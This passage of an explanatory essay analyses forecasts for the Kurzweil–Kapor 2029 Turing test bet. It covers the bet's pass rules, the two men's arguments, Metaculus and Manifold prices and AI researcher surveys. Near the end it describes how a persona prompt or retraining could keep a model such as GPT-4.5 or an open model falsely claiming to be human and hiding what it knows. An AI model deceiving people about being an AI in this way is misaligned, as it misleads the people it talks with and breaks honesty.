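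- At least two of the three judges must say that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

Even a perfect imitator would often miss these marks. If judges couldn't tell the computer from the people and ranked all four at random, the computer would reach the ranking mark in 56% of trials. In one of the typed tests, judges called real people human only 66% of the time, and at that rate the computer would convince at least two of the three judges in 73% of trials. It would therefore pass both parts in about half of all trials.

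The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't say how many the computer has to pass. The perfect imitator would succeed in almost nine sessions out of ten if one pass is enough, but in about one out of eight if it has to pass all three. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third person acceptable to both will have to settle this.

### Why each man expected to win

Kapor argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that people have bodies, feelings and awareness, and learn mostly from experience. Much of what they know about touch, perception or emotion is tacit, so nobody writes it down. Kurzweil wanted a machine to acquire knowledge by reading scanned books, but Kapor replied that the books wouldn't contain this tacit knowledge, and that a clever judge would find the gap by asking about it. Kapor also pointed to AI's history of inflated promises, such as the expert systems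 of the 1980s, which worked only in narrow fields.

Kurzweil replied in *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”* (2002) that machines would have bodies too, real or virtual, and could learn by dealing with people and watching them over the web. He argued that the machine's consciousness didn't matter because the test measures performance. He agreed that expert systems were a dead end, and expected success to come from copying the brain's methods of recognising patterns. He relied mainly on the pace of progress, arguing that information technologies were doubling in power every year and that the next thirty years would bring as much change as 140 years at the 2002 rate.

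Short tests have weakened Kapor's argument, since questions about human experience were among the least effective ways to expose a language model. Kapor also attacked Kurzweil's plan for machines to learn from a mass of written text, but that is roughly what worked. Reverse-engineering the brain, another part of the plan, contributed little. Kurzweil did support Kapor's side in arguing that a machine would need to *surpass* human intelligence to pass, because a made-up past is harder to defend than a real one, even for a person. Over two hours, the machine would have to keep its story consistent through far more messages than the 22 in a typical fifteen-minute game, and models still handle scattered information less well than people do.

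### An easier pass mark with harder judges

Matthew Barnett's question on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines people's forecasts, avoids some of the gaps in the bet's rules. *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) asks for the date on which somebody publishes a credible report of an AI passing such a test. "Long" means at least two hours of conversation. "Informed" means the judges and the human candidates all have expert knowledge of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means they all do their best to make the machine lose.

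The pass mark, by contrast, is low. At least half the judges must rate the machine more human than at least 20% of the people. With five people in the test, the machine only has to beat the least convincing one. A perfect imitator would do that with five judges out of six, and a considerably worse one could still pass. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate would have met this mark, but that test was neither long nor informed.

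### Eight months of waiting

Metaculus reports the median forecast, the date by which forecasters think there is an even chance that the event will have happened. On 22 February 2025, the median for the long test was 4 December 2028. By 17 October 2025, it had moved to 10 May 2029. The expected wait fell only from just over 45 months to just under 43, although almost eight months had passed.

Some of that slippage follows simply from time passing without a test. The February forecast gave a 25% chance that the test would come by May 2026, which implies a chance of roughly 10% for the eight months to October. When those months passed without a test, forecasters had to move that 10% to later dates. That alone would put the new median where the old forecast had reached 55%, which is up to 11 months after the old median. The median moved back only five months, so forecasters hadn't become more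 pessimistic, and events may even have encouraged them somewhat.

The forecast can't have moved much, though, and the biggest event in those months was the GPT-4.5 result, which Jones and Bergen published in March 2025. One reason is that a five-minute test with a student is weak evidence about a two-hour test with an expert. Another is that the question depends on somebody organising and publishing a suitable test, which a better chatbot doesn't bring about. The forecast may also have been partly out of date, because the number of forecasters rose only from 171 to 175.

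The bet shows how much it matters whether someone has arranged to hold the test. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the bet to Metaculus users as a separate question, and the forecast stood at 85% on 30 October 2025. The long-test forecast on the same day implied only about a 55% chance by the end of 2029. The bet's figure is higher even though its pass mark is stricter. This may be because the Long Now Foundation plans a final session in 2029, whereas nobody has promised to hold the other test, and because the bet doesn't require expert judges. The two groups of forecasters also differ, with 525 people on one question and 175 on the other.

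### A test of 25 minutes

A more recent Metaculus forecast, of when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear, has moved the other way. To qualify, a system must meet four conditions, one of which is passing a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver medal. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, the 2018 finals had four judges, who each questioned a bot and a person for 25 minutes in each of four rounds, and a bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. According to the post, this is the hardest of the four conditions because judges can keep pressing on any weak point.

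On 20 June 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for this system was 23 June 2028. By 26 October, it had moved almost ten months earlier, to 3 September 2027. A system has to meet all four conditions, so these forecasters must expect a pass on the 25-minute test by then. They may have become more confident about the other conditions rather than about conversation. The October forecast also gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters had probably not updated, or thought that a qualifying system already existed.

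The wording of a forecasting question can also leave it without an answer. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) had a median of July 2031, from five forecasters. Metaculus closed the question as "Ambiguous" in March 2025, long after the contest had ended.

### Another market on the same bet

On the site Manifold, people trade on future events with play money, and the price of a "yes" share serves as a probability. The main market on the bet, which Daniel Reeves set up, had 985 traders by June 2026. A smaller one, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, pays out only when the Long Now Foundation names a winner.

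| Date | Where | Chance that Kurzweil wins |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Manifold, main market | 58% |
| July 2025 | Manifold, smaller market | 60% |
| September and October 2025 | Metaculus | 85% |
| November 2025 | Manifold, main market | 52% |
| June 2026 | Manifold, main market | 54% |

The price on the main market fell slightly between April 2025 and June 2026, even though GPT-5 and full-duplex voice systems were released and general ability rose substantially. Traders on a related market, Manifold's *AGI When?*, suggest why. One argues that no company will ever train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules. Others note that nobody seems to have scheduled a test, and that the bet may end with one of the two men conceding.

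*AGI When?* is a market on the year in which an AI able to pass a high-quality Turing test will exist. Its headline figure, an average over possible years, moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2046 in May 2026. The change may overstate the loss of confidence, because everything after 2048 is counted as 2049 and a shift of money towards that last year moves the average a long way. Still, an average of 2046 leaves at most about 15% for all the years before 2030. That is inconsistent with the 54% chance, a month later, that a machine will pass the bet's own demanding test by then. At least one of the two prices was badly wrong, so a single market price for a distant date deserves little weight.

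### What AI researchers predicted

Surveys of researchers avoid the question of who will hold a test by asking when a task will be *feasible*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Several of the survey's tasks are close to conversation, such as handling telephone banking as well as human operators, including unusual requests, "without annoying customers more than humans". Another is reading a text aloud so that an expert listener can't distinguish the recording from a voice actor's.

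*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports an earlier survey, from 2019, that gives individual dates for some of these tasks. The table shows the median number of years researchers thought it would take for each task to have an even chance of success.

| Task | Years from 2019 | Year | Researchers asked | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good school history essay | 25 | 2044 | 4 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 could write one by 2023 |
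| Speech like a voice actor's | 7 | 2026 | 6 | Short clips fooled ordinary listeners |
| Transcribing accented speech in noise | 7 | 2026 | 5 | Voice systems still misheard names in March |
| Telephone banking | 30 | 2049 | 2 | The best system solved about 85% of similar test calls |

Each date is based on so few answers that it is little more than an anecdote. The telephone banking figure is the midpoint between one researcher's answer of 10 years and another's of 50. The essay forecast was about two decades too late. The speech forecast looks about right, but the clips were short and the listeners weren't experts. The telephone banking forecast of 2049 now looks very late, although the benchmark has no score for human operators and doesn't measure annoyance.

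Larger surveys have a mixed record. Levermore (2023) scored researchers' 2016 forecasts of when specific tasks would be done. The forecasts implied that nine tasks would be done by early 2023, and Levermore judged that ten had been. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.21. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Making every forecast 1.5 times slower would have worsened the score to 0.26, and making every forecast 1.5 times faster would have worsened it to 0.29. Some judgements about which tasks were done were subjective, but the 2016 forecasts were not biased towards being late.

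Some recent forecasts have been too cautious. In mid-2022, researchers thought AI was still years from writing school essays and answering easily looked-up questions. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), ChatGPT and GPT-4 managed both within months. In 2021, professional forecasters expected the top score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 67.5%. Grace and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 task forecasts they could compare with 2016 had moved later, despite six or seven years of progress. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT came out, the forecast dates moved earlier by an average of one year.

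Wording matters in surveys too. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, and the other half for its probability by certain fixed years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first wording gave a forecast of 17 years and the second 34. Forecasts can also shift between surveys because different people answered, even if no one changed their mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one remedy, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that repeatedly surveys the same experts.

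### Why a trend line is a poor guide here

Forecasters could instead extend a measured trend, such as the growth in general capability, but any test of conversation soon stops giving useful results. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 shows how quickly this can happen. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* compares that score with 60% for typical people. By October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the best score before 2027 to be 96.5%. A straight line through o3's score and that forecast would pass 100% early in 2027. The win rate in a three-party Turing test is already past the point where it is useful.

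Conditions also change from one test to the next, as they have since the Loebner contests. Kurzweil and Kapor's bet fixes the format by requiring candidates to use instant messages as people understood them in 2001. But the judges in 2029 will have had years of experience with chatbots, which nobody had when the two men agreed the terms.

It is uncertain how much that experience will help. *the diligent turing test* argues that machines become easier to distinguish as judges learn more. In its example, an AI answers a child's question by mentioning "sneetches", creatures from a Dr. Seuss book. The child knows the word and sees nothing odd, but an adult would realise that few people would use it. If governments froze today's models but let people keep using them, win rates would fall as users learned the models' habits. That is plausible over years, although the typed tests found no advantage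 for frequent chatbot users.

The hardest problem for forecasters is that developers train their models to say they are AI. A model's ability to pass as a person can therefore change separately from its behaviour in ordinary use, so a trend in one doesn't predict the other. Traders who think this training decides the bet probably overstate its effect, since a persona prompt was enough to keep GPT-4.5 claiming to be human for five minutes. A two-hour session with a judge who keeps telling the model to stop pretending is a harder test of that prompt. But the bet's rules let whoever calls a session choose the computer, and anyone can download an open model such as LLaMa and retrain it to stay in character. The model would also have to avoid showing more knowledge than a person would have. Steve Worswick, who built the chatbot Mitsuku, pointed out that a bot reveals itself if it gives the exact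 population of Norway.

Kurzweil's chance of winning the bet is thus the product of several probabilities. A forecaster might put the chance that the 2029 session takes place at 95%, the chance that somebody enters a model built to deceive at 75%, and the chance that such a model passes at 75%. Kurzweil's chance of winning would then be 53%, about the probability on Manifold, even though the forecaster thinks a suitable model would probably pass. If the committee instead tested an ordinary commercial assistant, a judge could expose it by asking whether it was an AI. Kapor would then win, but the result would not show how well a machine can imitate a person.
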